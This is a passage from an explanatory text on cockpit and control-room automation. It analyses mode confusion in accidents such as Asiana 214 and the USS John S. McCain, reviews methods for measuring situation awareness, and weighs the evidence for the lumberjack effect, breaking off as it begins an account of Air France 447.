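The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with about 33 hours on the type. Beside him sat an instructor on his first flight in that role, and a third pilot watched from the seat behind. The airport's glideslope signal was out of service, so they had to judge the descent largely by eye. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, reconstructs the approach from the NTSB's report:

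1. A controller told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the runway. They descended too slowly, and about five and a half miles out they were 450 feet too high.
2. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet in the altitude selector. This was the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing.
3. To lose height faster, he selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. That altitude was now above them. The autothrottle added thrust and the autopilot raised the nose.
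4. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves them where they are.
5. At about 500 feet the aircraft was close to the correct path and exactly at its target speed of 137 knots. But the engines were still at idle, and the speed went on falling.
6. At about 90 feet and 110 knots the instructor called out "speed" and pushed the levers forward. The engines could not build up thrust in time, and the aircraft struck the seawall.

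The unwanted climb was an automation surprise, and the pilot noticed it immediately. William Bramble of the NTSB explained that the climb occurred because the pilot had apparently forgotten changing the selected altitude less than a minute before (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). In flight level change mode, the aircraft would have descended if the selected altitude had still been below it.

The more important mode confusion came after his correction. He believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would resume holding the speed after he moved the levers. He also relied on a protective feature that normally switches the autothrottle on if the speed drops too low, but this feature does not operate in HOLD. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, he later told investigators he was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far.

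HOLD had been harmless a few minutes earlier, when the aircraft was descending through 6,300 feet, because the autopilot was keeping the speed at 210 knots by raising and lowering the nose. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, he was using the nose to control the flight path, and neither he nor the automation was controlling the speed. The crew at Bangalore in 1990 had lost speed in much the same way. What HOLD means for a pilot therefore depends on whether something else is controlling the speed, which the word on the display does not indicate.

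None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD, although the flight mode annunciator marked it for ten seconds. The airline's procedures required the pilot flying to announce that he was selecting flight level change, but he had not done so, and the instructor was probably busy setting the flaps. The teaching situation had also blurred their roles, with the instructor making some of the selections himself and the pilot flying more deferential than a captain normally would be. Their belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed then affected where they looked. Bramble estimated that the instructor did not notice the falling speed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying for at least 24 seconds.

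The crew came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. After the autopilot was off, the pilot flying asked for the flight directors to be switched off. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit, not mentioned in the 777 manuals, of turning both off and then turning the instructor's side back on. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, shows that the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and held 137 knots.

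Mode confusion was one link in a longer chain. The crew had already mismanaged the descent, and at 500 feet the idle engines and the high rate of descent should have led them to abandon the landing under the airline's own rules. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the probable cause in four parts:

- the crew's mismanagement of the descent
- the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control
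- inadequate monitoring of the airspeed
- the delay in abandoning the landing once the crew knew they were too low and too slow

The board listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, saying that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described it inadequately and that it "increased the likelihood of mode error". It also listed poor communication about the automation, the pilot's lack of training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

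### Pilots or design

Boeing and Asiana both placed primary responsibility on the pilots, but they disagreed about the aircraft's role. Claims Journal's *Boeing's Automation Eyed in Asiana Crash Investigation* (2014) reported that Boeing told the NTSB all the aircraft's systems had worked as expected and "did not contribute to the accident". According to the trade publication AIN (2014), Asiana argued that inconsistent autothrottle logic had disabled the low-speed protection, that the alert for the autothrottle no longer holding the speed was inadequate, and that the low-speed warning came too late for a crew to recover.

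After the NTSB listed the system's complexity as a contributing factor, Boeing objected that the design had a long record of safe use. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* gives the company's figures as more than 200 million flight hours on several models and 55 million safe landings. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, also pointed out that Boeing's wide-body aircraft had used the same logic since the early 1980s. This record is good evidence that the design seldom leads to a crash, but weaker evidence that pilots understand it, since a pilot can hold a false belief about HOLD for a whole career without ever being in a situation where it matters.

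Other pilots had also misunderstood the autothrottle's hold mode. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, said one Asiana instructor knew of at least three occasions on which the autothrottle logic had confused other pilots. It also reports that other airlines had told Sumwalt their crews did not understand the hold mode well. An FAA test pilot was surprised in 2010 to find that the Boeing 787 could lose its speed protection in the same circumstances. According to HeraldNet's *NTSB weighs Boeing's role in 777 crash last year*, the FAA then required Boeing to add a warning to the 787's documents, but not to the 777's. The feature surprised even a regulator's test pilot, so ignorance of it cannot be blamed simply on a weak trainee.

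Unclear documentation may not fully explain the accident either. Sumwalt said of the protection's limits that "nowhere in the documentation is it clear", though a reader could piece the facts together. But a ground instructor at Asiana told investigators that he had warned his students, including the accident pilot, about this exception. If so, the pilot had been told the rule but did not recall it when he needed it. Three of Sarter and Woods's pilots had the same problem with the autothrottle at 40 knots. The instructor called the exception an "anomaly" and thought Boeing's manual should warn about it more explicitly, but Cox noted that Asiana never raised the matter with Boeing.

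NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) described the pilot as having a "faulty mental model" of the automation and held that both a simpler design and better training could reduce errors like his. It also judged that more practice flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped him notice the falling speed and add power. On that view, mode confusion explains why the autothrottle was not holding the speed, but not why three pilots failed to see the airspeed indicator for so long.

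### Nagoya 1994

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally pressed the lever that commands a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. The thrust increased and the aircraft began to rise above its approach path. The captain realised this and told him to disengage the mode, but the crew failed to do so. They then engaged the autopilot, which began to fly the go-around.

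The first officer kept pushing the control column forward to get back down to the runway. The autopilot responded by moving the adjustable tailplane, the large surface at the tail that balances the aircraft in pitch, to raise the nose. The two worked against each other until the tailplane was almost at its limit. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose so steeply that the aircraft stalled.

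This crew knew which mode they were in, because the captain had said so aloud, but they did not accurately understand how to leave it or what the autopilot would do when a pilot pushed against it. That mistake still counts as mode confusion. On many airliners a firm push on the column disconnects the autopilot, but on this aircraft it did not in go-around mode near the ground. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would have made the autopilot disconnect, but China Airlines had not yet installed it. The FAA named the accident as one of the reasons for its 1996 study of how crews and cockpit automation work together.

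### The USS John S. McCain

At 5.24 am on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the crowded approaches to Singapore. Ten sailors died. The crew believed they had lost steering, but the US Navy's investigation found that the steering had worked throughout and that they had transferred control of it to another station without realising it.

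The destroyer's bridge had touch screens from which sailors could control the rudder and the two propeller shafts. Control could pass between stations, and turning the wheel at one station had no effect while another controlled the steering. The steering therefore had modes, depending on which station was in control. The throttles also had modes. When they were linked, or "ganged", one command changed the speed of both shafts, and when they were not, each shaft needed a separate command.

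A few minutes before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and control the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring lee helm station, to take over the throttles. While transferring them, the sailors also transferred the steering. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship straight. After the transfer, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left, and he reported that he could no longer steer.

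The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The sailor at the lee helm reduced the speed of the left shaft only, apparently without realising that the throttles were not linked. The right shaft stayed at its earlier speed for 68 seconds, which turned the ship further to the left, towards the tanker. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, sailors in a compartment at the stern gained control of the rudder, and the sailor at the lee helm brought both shafts under control. By then it was too late to avoid the tanker.

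The evidence for mode confusion is stronger here than in most accidents because the crew acted on their false belief. They responded to a steering failure that had not happened, when the helmsman needed only to take back control of the steering. Their loss of situation awareness began with this mistake. The Navy found that nobody on the bridge clearly understood the forces acting on the ship or how it was moving relative to the tanker.

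The NTSB also investigated the collision and found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Several sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with a different steering system. The captain was running the steering in a backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take control without the other's agreement. The board also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

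### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot's radar and computers detect and classify flying objects. In semi-automatic mode a person has to order each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless someone stops it.

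The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad, and the aircraft did not return the signal that would have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired in what they believed was self-defence. These findings describe a false classification and perhaps automation bias, but they do not show that the crew misunderstood which mode the system was in or what that mode would do.

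The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, similarly concluded that crews trusted the automation uncritically, and that the Army had automated the work without properly preparing them to supervise it. The crews' uncritical trust is over-reliance, and the Army's failure to prepare them is what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

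The loss of the F/A-18 looks more like a mode error. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crews received an order to make their launchers ready, but no order to fire. The battery was set to engage automatically, so making a launcher ready was enough for it to fire. If that account is right, an order meant as preparation caused a launch because of the mode the system was in.

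## What situation awareness is and how it is measured

### Three levels of awareness

The crew of the *John S. McCain* lost track of how their ship was moving relative to the tanker. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, and most use a definition that the American engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

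The crew described earlier is descending at night towards an airport among hills. Their aircraft is at 9,000 feet, losing 1,500 feet a minute and covering four nautical miles a minute. A ridge 6,200 feet high lies eight miles ahead.

- **Perception (Level 1)** means knowing these numbers. A pilot who misreads the altimeter, or never looks up the height of the ridge, fails at this level.
- **Comprehension (Level 2)** means understanding that the ridge lies across their path and that they must stay above it until they have passed it. A pilot who has read every number correctly but thinks the ridge is already behind them fails here.
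- **Projection (Level 3)** means working out that they will reach the ridge in two minutes, at 6,000 feet, which is 200 feet too low. A pilot who knows the ridge is ahead, but feels safe because the aircraft is now 2,800 feet above it, fails here.

The word "loss" is a little misleading, because all of these pilots have a picture of the situation, but a wrong one. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, made this point in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), a conference volume edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. He doubted that people in such accidents were ever "totally without" some concept of the world around them, and thought that faulty pictures caused far more trouble than missing ones. A pilot would probably notice having no picture at all, but may feel well informed with a faulty one.

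Endsley's talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, presented awareness as the product of attention, perception and memory, and as a stage before decision and action. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also stressed that awareness is distinct from the choices people make with it. A crew may know about a ridge ahead and still decide badly, or may turn away from it for some other reason without knowing it is there. Researchers therefore have to measure awareness separately from how the flight turns out.

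Endsley's model describes what one person knows, but not all researchers accept the individual as the starting point. Some study how much team members' understanding of a situation overlaps. Others attribute awareness to the whole system of people and instruments, in which no one person needs to know everything. Most measures, however, test individuals.

### Where mode awareness fits

Endsley's list of what a pilot should be aware of includes terrain, weather, speed, altitude and the state of the aircraft's own systems, such as flight modes, fuel and radio settings. Mode awareness is therefore situation awareness of the automation, and the same three levels apply to it. The Asiana pilots failed at perception when they missed the change to HOLD, but the pilot flying would have been wrong even if he had read the display, because he misunderstood what HOLD did.

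A crew can have mode awareness and still misjudge the situation outside the aircraft. For example, the pilots approaching the ridge might know that the autopilot will hold 1,500 feet a minute but not realise that this will take them into the hill.

The crew can also understand the terrain but be wrong about the mode. Suppose they know where the ridge is and plan to level off at 8,000 feet until they have crossed it, but wrongly believe that altitude capture is armed. They expect to clear the ridge, but they will hit it. A mistake about the mode usually leads to a mistake about where the aircraft will be, because the crew have to know what the autopilot will do to project its position.

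### Freezing the simulation

New systems often have to maintain or improve their operators' situation awareness before a buyer will accept them, but according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) testers have no single standard way of measuring it. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 different tools. The one with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley devised. The recommended procedure is as follows:

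1. The researchers analyse the task to find out what the operator needs to know, and write questions for all three levels. For the crew near the ridge these might be "What is your altitude?", "Is there high ground between you and the airport?" and "How high will you be when you reach it?"
2. The participants practise with the method in three to five training trials.
3. At a random moment, at least three minutes into the test, the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the displays.
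4. The participant answers about 10 to 15 questions within two minutes.
5. The simulation resumes. The researchers freeze it again after another three to six minutes, at least two or three times in each scenario.
6. The researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, and keep the scores for the three levels separate.

The random timing prevents participants from preparing, and the blank screens force them to answer from what they already know.

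Sarter and Woods objected that the questions may change what a person is aware of. A pilot who had not thought about high ground for ten minutes may remember it when asked, and then continue the flight with better awareness than before. Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, and none detected either effect. These findings don't settle the objection, because a question can improve a pilot's awareness without disturbing their flying, and Moens and colleagues consider it unresolved.

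Hitchcock was uneasy about scoring people against the experimenter's picture of the situation. Pilots and controllers can measure altitude from sea level or from the ground below, so in hilly country one pilot could answer 9,000 feet and another 4,000, and both could be right. Careful wording solves this problem, but someone still has to decide which facts matter, and poorly chosen questions will produce precise scores that measure the wrong thing.

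SAGAT also cannot be used in real flight, because it requires freezing the task. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during simulated tasks to look for signals that could measure situation awareness without a freeze. Such signals also vary with workload and stress, which makes them hard to interpret. Eye tracking is easier to interpret, but it records only where people look, which is evidence of what they perceived but little evidence of whether they understood it.

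### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions participants while they work, without freezing the task and with all the displays visible. A researcher asks one question at a time and records the answer and how long it took. The researcher can make the questions seem part of the job, for instance by playing a colleague. Participants may put off a question until they have time for it.

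Response time matters because participants can look up answers they do not know. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, will respond faster than someone who has to search. SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find a fact, whereas SAGAT requires the person to have it in mind. SPAM's standard is arguably more realistic for a pilot with forty instruments.

But a slow answer can also mean that the participant was busy, and SPAM scores tend to vary with workload. Letting participants postpone questions is also a problem, because they will answer mostly in quiet moments, when their awareness is probably at its best.

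*A systematic review and meta-analysis of direct, objective measures of SA* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods mainly on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between two display designs. As Moens and colleagues report the results, SAGAT detected such a difference in about 86 per cent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 per cent. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it did so in 94 per cent. SPAM was also more disruptive, with 6 of 15 studies finding that it harmed performance or increased workload.

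Endsley was comparing her own method with a rival, and the way she counted results probably flattered both. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined the part of the meta-analysis that dealt with performance. A paper received full marks for showing that awareness predicted performance if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation, however many others it had tested. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41 per cent chance of finding any one of them significant. The chance of finding at least one in three is much higher:

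1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Endsley had also averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, which gave 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations that 38 of the papers reported in detail, the average fell to 0.29, which means that differences in measured awareness account for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers tested a further 139 correlations without giving the figures. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

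Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate the sensitivity scores, but pointed out that these scores followed the same rule. This makes SAGAT's lead over SPAM hard to interpret, because a study that scores a dozen SAGAT questions separately has more chances to find a significant difference than one that reports a single response time. Separate scoring was also one of the conditions for counting as "used as intended". SAGAT may still be the better method, but the gap between 94 and 64 per cent is poor evidence of how much better it is.

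### Feeling aware and being aware

The easiest way to measure situation awareness is to ask people to rate their own. Participants do this after the task on a numbered scale, most often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Researchers can use the same form for pilots, nurses and train drivers.

Endsley compared such ratings with SAGAT and SPAM scores in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and the question-based measures, but most found no significant relationship. SART ratings rose with workload and with people's confidence in their answers. Participants who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness highly, even if they knew little. In one experiment, participants answered questions about the situation and said how sure they were of each answer. Those with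 higher SART ratings were more confident and less accurate.

Self-ratings therefore seem to measure how aware people feel. SAGAT scores are not always internally consistent, and this noise may partly explain why they correlate weakly with self-ratings. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 on a standard index where 1 is perfect. But noise in SAGAT would not explain why SART scores correlate with confidence and workload.

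People who use automation may therefore misjudge their own situation awareness when surveyed. The Tesla drivers who said Autopilot improved theirs could have been sincere and still have known less about the traffic than they did without it.

The feeling still matters, because it affects whether people check their instruments. A weak correlation does not show whether people generally feel too sure or too unsure, so researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, did this with 16 fighter pilots in simulated air combat. The pilots were least accurate and most overconfident on questions about what would happen next. It was a small study of one kind of flying, but if the pattern is general, people are least likely to double-check their predictions, even though those are most often wrong.

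### The charge of circularity

Writers on safety often treat loss of situation awareness as a cause of accidents. In the foreword to their conference volume, Gilson and colleagues wrote that it had "resulted in" the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of an Eastern Airlines flight into the Florida Everglades. Endsley called problems with situation awareness a major causal factor in 88 per cent of the airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 that involved human error.

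Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned against this use of the term. He thought it valuable as a description, because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings interact, but saw a danger that awareness would be "presented as the cause of itself". Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that situation awareness was a folk model, a familiar label that seems to explain behaviour and that no evidence can refute. Put as an argument, the objection is:

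1. After an accident, investigators conclude that the crew had lost situation awareness because the crew did not act as an aware crew would have.
2. They then give the loss of awareness as the cause of those same actions.
3. A cause explains an event only if there is some evidence for it besides the event itself.
4. Therefore the loss of awareness does not explain the accident.

Saying that an operator missed something because they lost situation awareness is like saying that someone cannot sleep because they have insomnia. The statement is true, but it only renames the problem, and a person who hears it may stop looking for the cause.

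Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness against the true state of the world, separately from how well the person performs. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley likewise argued that the critics had misunderstood her model. Their reply amounts to denying the first premise for experiments. If a researcher freezes the simulation two minutes before the ridge and the pilot says there is no high ground ahead, the researcher already has evidence of poor awareness, whether or not the pilot later hits the ridge.

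The reply refutes the claim that no evidence could count against the concept. Studies could have found that measured awareness was unrelated to performance, and some did. Bakdash and colleagues estimated that individual correlations could plausibly fall between −0.19 and 0.66. The modest average correlation also suggests that awareness and performance are different things, since two measures of the same thing should correlate far more strongly.

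Yet researchers can bring the circularity back by the way they handle their data. Endsley left out the non-significant correlations, arguing that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. That is reasonable in itself, but her analysis then treated awareness as relevant only where it had correlated with performance, so no result could have counted against the theory.

Even the full set of correlations does not fully establish whether better situation awareness makes pilots fly better, because skill and rest may improve both awareness and flying independently.

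### An accident with no measurement

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Endsley used the crash as an example of lost situation awareness. The flight could not be paused to ask the pilots what they knew, as a simulation can, so Endsley reconstructed the events as follows.

The first officer was flying, while the captain programmed the flight management system and spoke to the controller, who had no radar. They had left Miami an hour and a half late and accepted a late change of runway. The crew wanted to fly to Rozo, a radio beacon near the airport, so they entered the letter R, which identified Rozo on their chart. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course and several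 more to try to work out why. They turned back towards Cali but kept descending, and the ground proximity warning sounded before the impact.

"The crew lost situation awareness" covers at least two claims about this flight. The first is that the pilots were wrong about where the aircraft was going. There is good evidence for this apart from the crash, because they had asked to go to Rozo, the computer turned the aircraft towards Romeo, and they then spent minutes trying to understand the turn.

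The second claim is that the crew did not know how close the mountains were. Endsley noted that they were aware of their altitude but gave "no indication they had any idea of proximity to terrain". The evidence is that they kept descending and said nothing about the high ground. The claim is very probably true, because it is hard to see why pilots who knew would have continued. But it is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is what Flach objected to.

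Endsley's analysis of the equipment is more useful. The navigation display clearly showed the route across the ground but not the height of the terrain, so the pilots could see and correct their sideways error without any sign of the vertical one. The chart and the computer also used different naming conventions, which made it easy to enter the wrong beacon. Investigators can check both design features without guessing what the pilots were thinking, and engineers can change them. If investigators report only that the crew lost awareness, the likely result is advice to pay more attention. Dekker has complained that investigators and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as though it were an offence.

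Some accidents leave better evidence of what people believed. The helmsman of the *John S. McCain* reported a loss of steering, which would have been evidence of a false belief even if the ship had not collided with another.

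## How automation lowers situation awareness

### Three routes out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is an operator's reduced ability to detect a failure and take over after automation has been doing the work. The loop is the cycle of reading the instruments, deciding what to do, doing it and seeing the result. An operator who supervises automation still reads the instruments but no longer decides or acts. Accident investigators have to infer what a crew knew, but researchers have studied the problem directly by automating a task, measuring what the operator knows about it, and then making the automation fail.

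Part of the problem is that manual skill fades, as Bainbridge described. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris argued that lost situation awareness was another part, and named three ways automation can cause it.

Automation lowers situation awareness partly by reducing vigilance. Bainbridge had described how difficult it is to watch a system that seldom needs attention. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gave the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, leaving only one survivor on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. They relied on an automatic system to warn them of such a mistake, and it had failed.

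Automation also lowers situation awareness by shifting people from active to passive processing. A driver who has to choose between two roads must work out what the traffic reports mean for the journey, while one who only approves a computer's choice can read the same reports without working anything out. Consistent with this, memory research has found that people remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them. Unlike reduced vigilance, passive processing can affect someone who never looks away from the display.

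Third, automation changes feedback and can hide signs that a person doing the job by hand would notice. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side and needed more and more force to keep it level. This crew felt nothing until the autopilot was no longer holding the aircraft. It then rolled over and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

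### The 1995 experiment

Endsley and Kiris tested these ideas with a navigation task, in which students made decisions about a car journey. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, helped them to varying degrees. There were five levels of control:

1. The participant decided without help.
2. The system recommended an option, and the participant decided.
3. The system chose an option and carried it out if the participant agreed.
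4. The system carried out its choice unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. The researchers timed those decisions and asked questions to measure situation awareness.

Participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked by hand throughout. Intermediate levels of automation caused a smaller delay. Situation awareness followed a similar pattern, but only at the level of comprehension. People who had left the decisions to the system knew the individual facts about as well as the others, but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey.

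All participants saw the same information, so a change in feedback could not explain this result. They had no second task to distract them, and their knowledge of the basic facts suggests that they had been watching. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

The experiment is weaker evidence that poor awareness caused the slow decisions. Participants in the automated conditions had less practice at making such decisions that day, which could have slowed them by itself. The task was also far simpler than flying an aircraft, and the student participants had no long experience to draw on.

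If full automation is the problem, leaving the operator part of the job might solve it. Kaber and Endsley divided a control task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) and defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students then played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that got through, and there were always too many to eliminate. In two ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each. In two others, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

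*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that, while the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. The same help made recovery harder when the automation stopped. Students had better situation awareness, and less work, when the computer selected the options. This fits the theory poorly and differs from the 1995 result, in which handing over the decision lowered comprehension. One possible reason is that the boxes kept students very busy, so a student relieved of one job had more time to look at the screen.

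### The lumberjack effect

The more of a task automation does, the better people perform in routine operation and the worse they perform when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist, named this general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the lumberjacks' saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this claim by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree as higher if the automation did more of a given stage of the work or took over a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for instance, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug.

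The experiments used very different tasks and seldom reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rank orders. They used Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs. If people cope worse with a failure at each step up, performance is worse at the higher level in all three pairs, and tau is −1. If people cope best after medium automation and worst after high, performance is better at the higher level in one pair and worse in two, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

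| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows together show the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after the automation fails. The routine benefit is well supported, but four of the nine experiments did not find the harm after a failure. The evidence on awareness is the most mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. Because such errors are also poor performance, this introduces a little of the circularity that Flach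 had criticized.

Onnasch and her colleagues' most useful conclusion for designers was that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses the action. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also chose the action, and their average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured how people took over after a failure, and Onnasch and one of these colleagues had helped to run both. A sharp increase at that point is plausible and fits the passive-processing explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the average suggests.

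*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a study of twelve professional pilots, offers some separate support. With automation, the computer either did the whole of a targeting task or found and identified the target and left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision, but they tracked less accurately with no automation at all.

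The meta-analysis offered little support for a safe intermediate level of automation. Each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. Endsley and Kiris had been more optimistic about intermediate levels.

### Eight crews in a nuclear simulator

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson looked for the lumberjack effect in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find it. Eight crews of three experienced operators worked through procedures with an automated aid, at four levels of automation. In each scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed. The crews handled the fault no worse with more automation, and they had better situation awareness on the researchers' measure.

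Skraaning and Jamieson argued that the effect might be limited to simple laboratory tasks with mostly student participants. They thought that those who predict an effect in complex workplaces should have to show that it occurs there. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and doubted whether experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should build general principles from observations of complex systems.

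Endsley replied with several criticisms of the study:

- Eight crews are too few to detect most differences between four conditions.
- Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the operators probably expected a fault.
- The awareness measure was unvalidated. Operators rated the importance of eight plant readings at the end of each scenario, by which time they might have worked out what had gone wrong.
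- The operators had no competing tasks, and following a checklist keeps a person fairly involved in the work.
- The displays may have shown clearly what the automation was doing, which other studies have found to reduce the problem.

The first criticism is the most serious. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions is likely to detect a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of research. The study therefore cannot rule out a moderate lumberjack effect. The last two criticisms partly support Skraaning and Jamieson, because they imply that the effect can disappear in a well-designed control room.

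Endsley was less convincing about three other experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson had cited. One had six participants and another had three in each condition. Endsley dismissed them as too small to show that the effect was absent, but also counted their results as support because the differences ran in the expected direction. None of these differences was statistically significant, and trends in studies this small are poor evidence for the effect.

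The third experiment is more relevant because its participants were 20 professional air traffic controllers. An aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft improved their performance when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than controllers working by hand, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.14).

Endsley also reviewed a list of 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation. She classed 58 per cent as out-of-the-loop or awareness problems and 27 per cent as confusion about what the automation was doing, with some cases in both groups. The list is good evidence that experienced crews can fall out of the loop, but it does not show that more automation makes this more likely, because it has no matching record of flights with less automation or of flights on which automation prevented an accident.

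No study has yet tested enough expert crews in a realistic setting to show whether the effect exists there or how large it is. It is also uncertain how much of the harm comes from reduced situation awareness and how much from rusty skills or surprise. Endsley reasonably describes the lumberjack effect as a matter of probability, so one failure to find it proves little, but this also means that only a large body of evidence could refute the claim.

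The two sides even differ over what counts as an automation failure. Wickens objected that the valve had failed, not the automated aid. Endsley sided with Skraaning and Jamieson on this point, because operators in real plants often must deal with automation that works as designed in a situation it cannot handle. The crew of Air France 447, for example, faced an automatic system that switched itself off for a good reason.

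### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the recordings.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storm clouds. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had about 2,900 flying hours, and the other had about 6,500.

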